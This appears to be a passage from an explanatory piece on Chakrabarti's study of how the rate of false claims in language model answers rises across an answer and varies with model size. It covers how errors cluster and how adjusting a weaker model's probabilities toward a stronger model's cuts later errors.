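The last column is the starting rate increased by the relative rise. For the smallest model, this is 63.0% × 1.139, or about 72%. The figures in this column are approximate because Chakrabarti estimated the starting rate and the relative rise with different statistical methods.

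The largest model makes the fewest false claims at the end of its answers, even though its rate of false claims has the greatest relative rise. The rate rises by about 17 percentage points, compared with 23 for the model with 4 billion parameters, but the relative rise is larger because the rate starts lower. The overall share of supported claims also increases with model size on this test, from 37.1% to 75.2%. On two other sets of topics, the share mostly increases with size but falls slightly between the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

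Chakrabarti also found that a false claim was more likely after another false claim than after a true one, by a factor of 1.08 for the smallest model and 1.71 for the model with 8 billion parameters. Part of this difference arises because the smallest model's next claim was false 74% of the time even after a true claim, so its ratio couldn't have exceeded 1.35. The odds ratio, which has no such limit, still rises from about 1.4 to 2.4. But even after a false claim, the larger model's next claim was false only about 50% of the time, compared with 80% for the smallest.

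Errors could also cluster without causing one another. A model may begin with the best-known facts about a subject and move on to obscure ones, where several claims in a row are likely to be wrong. Chakrabarti tried to reduce this problem by looking only at answers with both true and false claims, but difficulty can also vary within an answer.

In a more direct test, Chakrabarti adjusted a model's probabilities when its predictions differed sharply from those of a stronger model. The adjustment reduced the spread of the disagreement while keeping the average disagreement the same, and it cut the rate of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. Because the adjustment used the stronger model's probabilities, it may have steered the weaker model towards facts it lacked as well as stopping its errors from spreading.
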